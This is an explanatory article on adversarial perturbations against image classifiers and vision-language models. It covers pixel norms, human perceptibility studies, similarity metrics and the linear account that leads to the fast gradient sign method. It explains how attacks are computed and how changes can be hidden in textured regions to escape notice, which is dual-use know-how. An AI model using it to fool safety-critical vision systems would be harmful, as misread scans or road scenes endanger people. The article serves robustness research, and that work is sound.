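# Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations and the Limits of Pixel-Level Robustness in Safety-Critical Vision

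## Digital images, classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning system, meant to produce a wrong output. In computer vision the input is a digital image, and the change can be too slight for a person to see. Researchers first described the effect in 2013 in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. They have since found it in nearly every kind of vision system they have tested. The effect is a safety concern because such systems may be used to steer cars or read medical scans.

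A picture whose pixel values have barely changed does not necessarily look the same to a person, nor is a system necessarily unsafe to rely on because it reacts to changes that nobody can see. Testing these two inferences requires some vocabulary, beginning with how a computer stores a picture.

### Pictures as numbers

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers that give the strengths of its red, green and blue components. The standard for PNG image files, *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025), calls the array of an image's red numbers a channel, and likewise for green and blue. Most everyday images use eight bits (one byte) for each number, which allows 256 intensity levels, the whole numbers from 0 to 255. A pixel with all three numbers at 0 is black, and one with all three at 255 is white.

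Machine-learning software usually rescales channel values first. For example, *ToTensor*, a conversion step in the widely used PyTorch library, maps the range 0 to 255 onto the range 0 to 1. This is why research papers often use fractions of 255. One level is 1/255, or about 0.004, and 8/255 is eight levels, about 3% of the full range. An attacker who may change each channel value by at most 8/255 can move a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can independently change every other red, green and blue value in the picture by up to the same amount. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because valid images have no negative intensities.

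A saved 8-bit image stores only whole levels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) calculate their perturbations with continuous numbers and then round each value to the nearest level. This rounding matters when the whole change is a level or two, though they point out that it rarely does when the allowed change is a tenth of the full range.

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. (The University of California, Irvine's dataset repository lists the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn as retracted, because images gathered from the web may contain sensitive information.)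 ImageNet has larger photographs, and its standard recognition task uses 1,000 classes. A common input size for ImageNet classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that, for CIFAR-10, takes 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, one per class. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest number. Suppose there are only three classes and a picture scores 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship. The softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the label is "cat".

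An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the image, so 3,072 axes for CIFAR-10. Changing the image slightly moves the point slightly, and the classifier's scores change smoothly as it moves. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores are equal. Crossing it changes the label abruptly, for example from "cat" to "dog", even though the image may look the same on both sides.

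The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct answer. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is 0.33 if the correct class is "cat" and 1.33 if it is "dog". Training a classifier means running it on many labelled images and adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce the loss.

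The training program decides which way to adjust the parameters by calculating a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. An attacker leaves the parameters as they are and instead calculates how the loss would change with each of the image's 3,072 channel values. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give the example of the red intensity at one pixel, where an increase shifts the output probabilities slightly. If the gradient entry for that red value is 0.5, one extra level adds about 0.5 × 1/255 = 0.002 to the loss. That change is tiny, but the gradient also gives the direction in which to adjust every other value in the image.

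### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, calculated by subtracting each original value from the corresponding altered one. A norm expresses the size of the perturbation as a single number. Carlini and Wagner describe three widely used norms, and four grey pixels are enough to show how they differ. If the pixel values change from 120, 64, 200 and 33 to 123, 64, 196 and 33, the perturbation is (+3, 0, −4, 0).

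- The L0 norm counts the values that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: $\sqrt{3^2 + 0^2 + (-4)^2 + 0^2} = 5$ levels, or 5/255 ≈ 0.020 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 4 levels, or 4/255 ≈ 0.016.

The perturbation (+2, +2, +2, +2), by comparison, has an L0 norm of 4, an L2 norm of 4 levels and an L-infinity norm of 2 levels. It is the larger of the two perturbations by L0 but the smaller by L2 and L-infinity, so whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm. For colour images, the L0 norm also depends on how changes are counted. Some researchers count every altered channel value, while Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs.

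Research on faint perturbations mostly measures them with the L-infinity norm, and the limit on their size is called the budget, written ε (epsilon). A budget of 8/255 limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so an attacker can alter all 150,528 of them. Carlini and Wagner note that none of the three norms measures human perception perfectly. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly note that the budget alone does not stop people from noticing a change.

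### The 2013 discovery

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, although the correct answer has not changed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly before it is altered and incorrectly afterwards, even when the two versions look identical. Adversarial examples became famous because the alterations are often invisible, but the definition used here does not require invisibility.

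The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. On ImageNet photographs, the average root-mean-square distortion (the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values) was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels out of 255.

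*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced a quick one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method, explains why imperceptible changes that fool a classifier were awkward for computer vision. Many people in the field had been using the internal features of neural networks to approximate perceptual similarity, assuming that similar-looking images have similar features. But the networks placed pairs of images that no one could tell apart in entirely different classes.

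The other surprise was that an altered image often caused errors in models it had not been made for, including networks with a different design and networks trained on different images. This suggests that the errors have a common cause, since a perturbation made for one network would probably have little effect on another if each had merely picked up its own quirks.

A second group came to the subject from computer security. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013 and later posted online, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied how easily an adversary could evade a learned filter. Earlier work had answered this for linear classifiers and a few other simple types. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient of the classifier's score, so their method applies to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input, including neural networks.

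Biggio and colleagues made a classifier read a handwritten "3" as a "7" by visibly altering the image. They capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels summed over the digit's 784 pixels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably mislabelled it. Their main experiment tested detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted certain keywords in each file. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing content tends to break a PDF. With 5 to 10 additions, almost every malicious file got past a linear detector. Human perception plays no part in that result. Biggio and colleagues were studying a security weakness, while Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand how networks represent pictures, and later papers took up both concerns without always distinguishing them.

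Better optimisation soon reduced the size of the perturbations further. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 photographs that it had labelled correctly, and succeeded on all of them. They report that they could produce any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each value, a change of one level. However, their average L-infinity norm was 0.004, or one level, when any wrong label would do, and 0.01, or about two and a half levels, when the target was the label that the classifier had rated least likely.

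The problem persists in vision-language models, which take a picture together with text and answer in words, and which have succeeded plain classifiers in many uses. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that targets only the image-processing part of such a model, and concludes that current models remain vulnerable. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defences, calls the weakness a major obstacle to reliable deployment. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports attacks on these models that replace one meaning with another within a budget of 4/255.

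### Noise, fog, stickers and optimised perturbations

A classifier's failure on an image that a person recognizes easily can have several different causes, and a result about one cause often provides little evidence about the others.

Fog is a natural corruption that can change pixel values a great deal, but everyone can see it and nobody designed it to cause errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 such corruptions, including snow, motion blur and image compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. It measures average performance over conditions that a camera might plausibly meet, whereas adversarial tests measure the worst case within a perturbation budget. The network ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, an older design, on clean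 images and 66% as many in fog. This smaller relative lead fits the paper's broader finding that years of progress on clean images had barely changed how steeply accuracy falls under corruption.

Random noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, can be as faint as an adversarial perturbation and change as many values, but its direction is not chosen to fool the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right on adversarial versions with far smaller changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that where the decision boundary is fairly flat, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation, measured in the L2 norm, to change the classifier's answer. The factor is roughly the square root of the number of values, which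 is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It drops to about 10 if an attacker can search even a randomly picked hundredth of the available directions.

An adversarial sticker is a deliberate, plainly visible change to a scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well, so the sticker's effect did not come only from looking like a toaster. A sticker changes few pixels but can change them by nearly the full range, so a classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel is not guaranteed to withstand a sticker. Brown and colleagues doubt that attackers need to hide the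 sticker, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who noticed it might take it for art.

The main subject from here on is the small optimised perturbation, which is as faint as light noise but, like the sticker, deliberately designed. Its effect depends on how its individual values line up with one particular picture. As a control, Veerabadran and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped version was the same size by every norm, but it lost most of its effect on the networks.

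## When a change to an image is invisible

Papers on adversarial examples usually call faint perturbations imperceptible, which can mean three different things. The strongest claim is that an observer cannot detect the change, so even someone who studies both pictures can only guess which is which. A weaker claim is that the observer does not notice the change, which depends on what they are doing at the time. Someone sorting holiday photographs may miss grain that they would find at once if they looked for it. The weakest claim is that the observer gives the altered picture the same label as before, as when a person sees coloured speckle all over a photograph of a panda and still labels it "panda".

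A change to an image that nobody can detect also goes unnoticed and doesn't alter the image's correct label. But a change that goes unnoticed or preserves the label may still be detectable. It therefore makes sense to call a change "imperceptible" only if nobody can detect it, and to state the viewing conditions.

Few attack papers test any of the three. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured perturbations with a norm over pixel values. A fifth of these assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well, half used norms because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification. "Imperceptible" often means only "within the budget", and budgets vary. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds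 perturbations to photographs so that image generators cannot learn to imitate them. It keeps to 4/255 and warns that larger budgets, such as the 32/255 of an earlier method, tend to add noise that people easily see. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) chose 16/255 for printed ballots by a vote of six election security experts.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested the claim about labels. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw versions altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw versions altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people too.

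| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the average share of images that people labelled correctly. The changes were large, since 0.1 is about 25 levels and an L2 norm of 6 over 3,072 values is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens at 8/255, where *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports some shifts in the class that people perceive. But it does show that a norm isn't enough to settle even the weakest claim, because people labelled 79% of images correctly under one change and 36% under another of the same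 L-infinity size.

The scores are also weak evidence about visibility. People labelled 97% of the altered digits correctly although about 38 of the 784 pixels differed, and they may well have seen every changed pixel. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the label is a proxy, and that whether people can tell altered images from unaltered ones is a separate question.

### Contrast, distance and display

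Vision scientists measure detection with the just-noticeable difference, the size of change that an observer detects at a fixed rate above chance. If observers must say which of two pictures contains the change, guessing is right 50% of the time, and an experimenter might set the threshold at the size they identify correctly 75% of the time. People still sometimes detect smaller changes, so no sharp line separates visible from invisible.

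The eye responds to light, not to intensity levels, so the levels have to be converted first. On a standard sRGB display, a grey pixel of value *v* gives off this fraction of the light of a white one (the darkest few values follow a slightly different rule):

$$L = \left(\frac{v/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

Suppose a perturbation turns a uniform grey area with pixel value 128 into one-pixel stripes, alternately 8 levels above and below that value. The bright stripes (136) have luminance L = 0.246, and the dark ones (120) have L = 0.188. Luminance contrast is the difference divided by the sum, 0.058/0.434, or about 13%. Stripes one level above and below 128 have a contrast of about 1.7%.

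Whether a person can see stripes with a contrast of 13% depends on how fine the stripes look at the viewing distance. Spatial frequency measures this fineness as the number of light–dark cycles per degree of visual angle. A monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 cm, shows about 40 pixels per degree. Each cycle takes two pixels, so the stripes have about 20 cycles per degree. People are most sensitive at a few cycles per degree, where they can detect contrasts below 1%. Sensitivity falls steeply for finer patterns, and people can't see patterns beyond about 50 or 60 cycles per degree. At 20 cycles per degree, the threshold on a bright screen is very roughly several per cent, so most people could see the 8-level stripes but few could see the 1-level ones.

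From twice as far away the same stripes have 40 cycles per degree, and even the 8-level version probably disappears. If the viewer instead stays put and enlarges the picture fourfold, the frequency drops to 5 cycles per degree and the 1-level stripes may become visible. (Real perturbations are less regular than stripes. Neighbouring pixels often happen to move the same way, which adds coarser variation that the eye picks up more easily.)

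The contrast produced by a given change in pixel levels also depends on the display, the original pixel value and the room light. Varying a pixel by eight levels either side of 128 gives a contrast of 13%, but the same variation gives 34% around a dark value of 40 and only 8% around a bright value of 220. Room light reduces contrast most in dark areas. If reflections add 2% of the screen's white to every pixel, the 34% falls to 18%, while the 13% falls only to 12%.

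Whether a change is visible also depends on how the observer compares the images. Flipping between two versions in the same place on a screen makes small differences flicker, which is about the easiest way to find them. When the versions are side by side, the observer has to remember details of one while looking at the other. An observer who sees only one version can only judge whether it looks like a normal photograph.

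### Masking by texture

The same stripes can be obvious on clear sky and invisible in foliage. In a textureless patch of sky, the perturbation raises the contrast from zero to 13%. In leaves whose pixels already alternate between 88 and 168, the contrast starts at 60%, and adding the 8-level stripes in step with the leaves gives 80 and 176, a contrast of 69%. Telling 69% from 60% is much harder than telling 13% from zero, because the smallest increase that people can detect grows with the contrast already there. This effect, called masking, is strongest when the existing texture is about as fine as the added pattern.

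In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) compared a standard attack, which spreads its changes evenly, with one that hides them in textured regions, where the grey values vary a lot. Both attacks had to make the network at least 99% certain of a wrong label, a demanding target that tends to make the changes visible. Thirty-five people saw pairs of pictures made from 80 ImageNet photographs, each pair for five seconds, and said whether the two pictures were identical. They called the pair identical less than half the time for the standard attack and more than half the time for the texture-based one.

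Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people do not perceive the texture-based images as different from the originals. Their data do not fully support this, because participants called an original and its texture-based version identical significantly less often than they did two identical images. The changes became much harder to see, but some people still saw some of them.

### Where people start to notice

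If a norm matched perception, people would begin to notice every kind of change at the same norm value. Sen and colleagues tested this with three photographs popular in attack research (a panda, a macaw and a cat), each 299 by 299 pixels. For each photograph they prepared ten patterns. Eight were simple, such as a block in the middle of the picture or scattered red dots, and two came from standard attacks on the Inception v3 classifier. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern step by step and submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They could go back to the original at any time.

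The experiment took 33 minutes on average, and attention was a problem. To check for it, Sen and colleagues made the picture suddenly very noisy at step 20 in four of the 34 trials. They excluded anyone who responded outside steps 18 to 22 in any of these four trials, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

On the panda image, people noticed the pattern from the fast gradient sign method when its L-infinity norm was 4 levels. The usual budget is 8, so it allows changes that an observer with the original would notice. On the cat image, participants did not notice a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels until it reached 35 levels, but Inception v3's output changed from cat to lynx at 20. Changes between 20 and 35 levels therefore altered the network's output without the typical participant noticing, and a defence built for a budget of 8 would not cover them.

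The longer version of the study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), shows how much the location of a change matters. It compared two patterns that each changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by equal amounts. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the values were scattered over the picture, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. For the same amount of change, every pixel norm gives both patterns the same value, because a norm doesn't depend on where in the picture the changes are.

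Sen and colleagues also divided the largest threshold by the smallest for each photograph. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was about 14 for all three photographs by the L-infinity norm and between 90 and 143 by the L2 norm. For SSIM, a similarity score discussed below, it exceeded 11,000. These ratios are not a fair way to rank the measures, because squaring a measure squares its ratio without changing which images it rates as closer. But rescaling cannot reduce any of these ratios to 1, so no single cut-off in any of these measures matches what people saw.

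The test used only three photographs, and participants decided for themselves when a difference was "just noticeable", so a cautious person would have reported a higher threshold than a bold one. Sen and colleagues also point out that someone checking images in practice may not have the original, so the test was easier than real inspection in that respect.

### Spotting altered images without the original

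In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how seeing the original image affects people's ability to spot an altered one. They ran 20 published attacks on six sets of images and collected more than 30,000 judgements, mostly from computer science students. Participants flagged 75.9% of altered images when they could compare each with its original, 62.2% when they judged single images after seeing three clean examples from the same collection, and 67.9% when they had neither the original nor examples.

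Those averages overstate how visible faint perturbations are, because half of the 20 attacks were backdoor attacks. These tamper with a model so that a special mark in the image triggers an error, and some of the marks were plainly visible patches. For attacks that add faint noise to the input of an untampered model, people flagged 62.0% of the altered images when shown the original and 49.4% when shown clean examples. These attacks used a default budget of 8 levels where they needed one. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, produced the least visible noise. People spotted it in only 23.3% of side-by-side comparisons.

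Participants caught more altered images when given no examples than when given three. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that adversarial images go unnoticed by people who do not know the dataset. But participants without examples also flagged more of the unaltered images, 23.7% against 12.5%. Subtracting these false alarms from the detection rates leaves 44 percentage points without examples and 50 with them. Participants without examples were more likely to flag any image, and slightly worse at telling altered images from unaltered ones.

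Noise was harder to spot in ImageNet photographs than in pictures of digits on clean backgrounds, as expected from masking. But resizing may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 200 by 200 pixels, which averages out some fine noise, and enlarged the small images fourfold, which makes the noise coarser and easier to see.

They had first tried paid workers from an online marketplace, who flagged about half of the pairs whether the two images were identical or completely different. Careless answers like these can make any perturbation look invisible, which is a reason to distrust studies without attention checks.

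Two later experiments found very different detection rates at 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged photographs of birds one at a time. They did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but recognised most altered images from 4 levels up and over 80% at 8. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on vision-language models, people flagged 27.4% of altered images at 8 levels and 42% at 16.

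The bird survey was easier than it sounds because participants first saw an example altered by 8 levels, and their 50 images were ten photographs in five versions each, so a clean copy of every bird appeared in the series. The attacks also differed, and the pattern of the noise can matter as much as its size. The 2026 paper shows this with four attacks that all had a budget of 16 levels. Participants had to pick the 20 most altered-looking images out of 40, and they picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages are only relative, because all 40 images were altered and participants had to choose half. An even split would have given 50% for each attack.

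### Similarity metrics and colour distance

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often use formulas that try to predict how similar two pictures look. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small matching windows of the two images. In each window it multiplies three terms, for agreement in average brightness, in contrast and in pattern, and a score of 1 means that the windows are identical. The contrast term is

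$$\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values in each window and C is a small constant, commonly about 58.5 for 8-bit images. For the striped sky, σ goes from 0 to 8 and the term is 58.5/122.5, or 0.48. For the foliage it goes from 40 to 48 and the term is 0.98. SSIM therefore makes some allowance for texture. But the sky scores 0.48 from any distance, including from across a room, where nobody could see the stripes.

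Mantiuk (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 metrics against known properties of human sight and found that SSIM tends to give too much weight to fine detail (high spatial frequencies). Comparing the images at several scales reduces the problem. SSIM scores can also fail to reflect what a picture shows. Sharif and colleagues swapped the face in a portrait for another actor's, and the SSIM between the two pictures was 0.95. Adding uniform noise to the original portrait gave only 0.87. A picture of a horse scored 0.36 against a slightly shifted or rotated copy that looked much the same.

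LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the difference between the features it computes for each, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means the images are more similar. Mantiuk found that LPIPS can predict masking, but that metrics in general, including LPIPS, did badly on contrast constancy, which is people's tendency to see coarse and fine patterns of equal contrast as about equally strong once the patterns are well above the threshold. LPIPS also takes only pixel values as input, so like SSIM it gives the same score for every screen and viewing distance.

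In the study by Liu and colleagues, LPIPS correlated fairly well with how often people flagged images from noise-based attacks. The rank correlation was 0.81 when people had clean examples for comparison, while the correlation for the L-infinity norm was 0.05, partly because most of those attacks used the same budget and so the norm varied little. Across all 20 attacks, the correlation for LPIPS was 0.78 when people had the original and 0.59 when they had nothing to compare with.

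The visibility of a change also depends on its colour, which pixel norms don't measure. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) added noise of up to 15 levels in either direction to one channel of a bright green patch (red 15, green 240, blue 15). The noise was visible in the green channel but not in the blue, although the two changes are the same size under every norm. Much of the difference is due to brightness. Moving the green value across its 30-level range changes the patch's luminance by about 18% of white, while the same move in blue changes it by less than 0.1%.

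Zhao and colleagues replaced the norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with CIEDE2000, an international standard formula for how different two colours look. Its weights come from large studies of human observers. On 1,000 photographs, with a chosen wrong label as the target, the largest change to a pixel value rose on average from 8.5 to 15.6 levels, while the total colour difference fell by about 40%. Zhao and colleagues judged visibility from example images and the formula, not from an experiment with viewers. The formula compares colours pixel by pixel and does not account for texture, and they concede that their perturbations still show in smooth areas of weak colour, which would include an overcast sky.

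Some recent papers no longer call perturbations of 8/255 invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 and SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, worsening to 0.40 and 0.47 at 32/255. It does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible, arguing that a low distance in these metrics does not mean people cannot see the change.

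In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) present an attack that leaves a model's answer unchanged but distorts how confident the model appears to be in it. They give two everyday edits for comparison.

| Change to the image | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
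| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack is about as large as the crop and eleven times as large as the compression when measured by LPIPS, but much milder than the crop when measured by SSIM. We can't tell from either metric whether a person would see the attack, since a tiny shift of the whole picture looks nothing like a layer of noise. These figures are also averages, and the values vary widely between images, with LPIPS reaching 0.385 on the worst one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small, say that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images, and "make no claim of invisibility".

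## How many tiny changes add up to a different decision

An invisible perturbation changes each channel value very little, but it can change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image at once. A classifier combines these values into a few scores, and if every small change moves a score in the same direction, the effects add up. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear score, which multiplies each channel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products.

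### The largest change to a linear score

Suppose an image has *n* channel values, x₁ to xₙ, on the scale from 0 to 1. The score is

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

where the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". If a perturbation changes each value xᵢ by δᵢ, the score changes by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ, whatever the picture shows.

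Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and +ε, and each choice affects only its own product. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each product is then ε|wᵢ|, so the largest possible change is

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

or the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, if the weights are 2, −1, 0.5 and −3 and the budget is 0.01, the best moves are up, down, up and down, and the score rises by 0.01 × 6.5 = 0.065. Reversing all four moves lowers it by the same amount.

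*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave this derivation in 2014. If the average absolute weight is *m*, the largest change is εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of values, *n*, while the budget for each value stays the same. The derivation shows that a plain linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, whereas many researchers had blamed them on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. It also explains how a change at the limit of an image's precision can matter. An 8-bit file discards everything finer than one level. A classifier can safely ignore one difference of that size, but 150,528 of them may change its decision if they all push the same way.

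### Aligned and random changes

Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001 and the budget is one level. Moving one value by one level changes the score by 0.001 × 1/255, or about four millionths. If all 150,528 values move one level in the direction of their weight's sign, the score rises by about 0.59.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. In *n* coin tosses, the difference between the number of heads and tails is typically about √n, which here is 388. The score changes by about 388 × 0.0000039, or 0.0015. The aligned perturbation is the same size by every norm but has 388 times the effect.

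| Image | Channel values | Aligned change | Typical random change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 0.0031 | 0.00011 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.012 | 0.00022 | 55 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.59 | 0.0015 | 388 |

Whether a change of 0.59 matters depends on how far the score is from zero. Suppose the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog" and equals 1. An aligned change of one level reduces the lead to 0.41, and an aligned change of two levels reverses the decision. Random changes would need to be about 657 levels each to typically shift the score by 1, but an 8-bit channel has only 256 levels.

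A classifier of large images is not necessarily fragile. A larger image also contains more evidence for the correct class, so the lead may grow along with the amount by which an attacker can change the score. If the lead were 5.9, the attacker would need ten levels. A classifier is vulnerable only if its lead is small compared with the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. This is often true of trained networks, for reasons that researchers still debate.

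The ratio of √n also assumes that all the weights are the same size. If they followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 310. If a single value carried all the weight, random noise would do as much damage as a deliberate change of the same size, and ordinary testing would soon reveal the problem. Noise does not reveal the weakness because the weight is spread over many values.

### Why ordinary noise misses the bad direction

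Camera sensor noise is unrelated to a classifier's weights. To have even a tenth of the aligned effect, random one-level changes would have to move 55% of the 150,528 values the right way instead of the expected 50%. If the direction of each change is an independent coin toss, the probability of this is below 1 in 10³²⁶.

Some random noise affects a classifier more than average, so the classifier tolerates somewhat less noise than √n times the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives the example of a linear classifier with 2,500 input dimensions, for which √n is 50. If noise may cause errors at most 1% of the time, the classifier can withstand random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation.

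Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a general version for flat decision boundaries. Suppose an image is at distance *r* from the boundary, and someone adds a random perturbation drawn evenly from all those with an L2 norm of up to *R*. The probability of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

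If *R* is ten times *r*, this is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and too small to matter for a 224 by 224 image.

They also tested real networks. For each image, they looked for an adversarial perturbation and then tried 2,000 random ones, up to ten times as large. On ImageNet, the attack worked on 94% of images for the network ResNet50 and 97% for VGG19. Of these images, only 2.5% for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG19 changed label under any of the 2,000 random perturbations.

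On CIFAR-10, however, where each network distinguished only two classes, random perturbations of the same relative size changed the label of about 41% of susceptible images. Under the formula, the chance of at least one success in 2,000 tries is at most about 1 in 5,000. The discrepancy may arise because the real boundaries curve, or because the attack searched along only one direction for each image and overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half as large, the formula would allow about a 1% chance of success on each try, and at least one of 2,000 tries could easily succeed.

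Some evidence suggests that real decision boundaries are close to flat. *Robustness of classifiers* predicts that, if the boundary is nearly flat, an attacker limited to a random hundredth of the directions needs a perturbation ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does. For VGG-19, the average ratio over 1,000 images was within 4% of that prediction.

A more direct test of alignment is to turn the perturbation upside down, as Veerabadran and colleagues did. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested perturbations of 32 levels on two networks that they had not used to create the perturbations. The attacks succeeded on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the class and the condition. The same perturbations turned upside down changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' predictions.

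Training on noisy images gives little protection against adversarial ones, because random noise seldom points in the harmful direction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

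### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network's loss is not a linear function of the image, but over a short enough distance it is nearly linear. If gᵢ is the gradient entry for channel value *i*, a small perturbation changes the loss *J* as follows:

$$J(x + \delta) \approx J(x) + g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$$

This is the linear score again, with gradient entries in place of weights. The best perturbation within the budget therefore moves every value by ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign:

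$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

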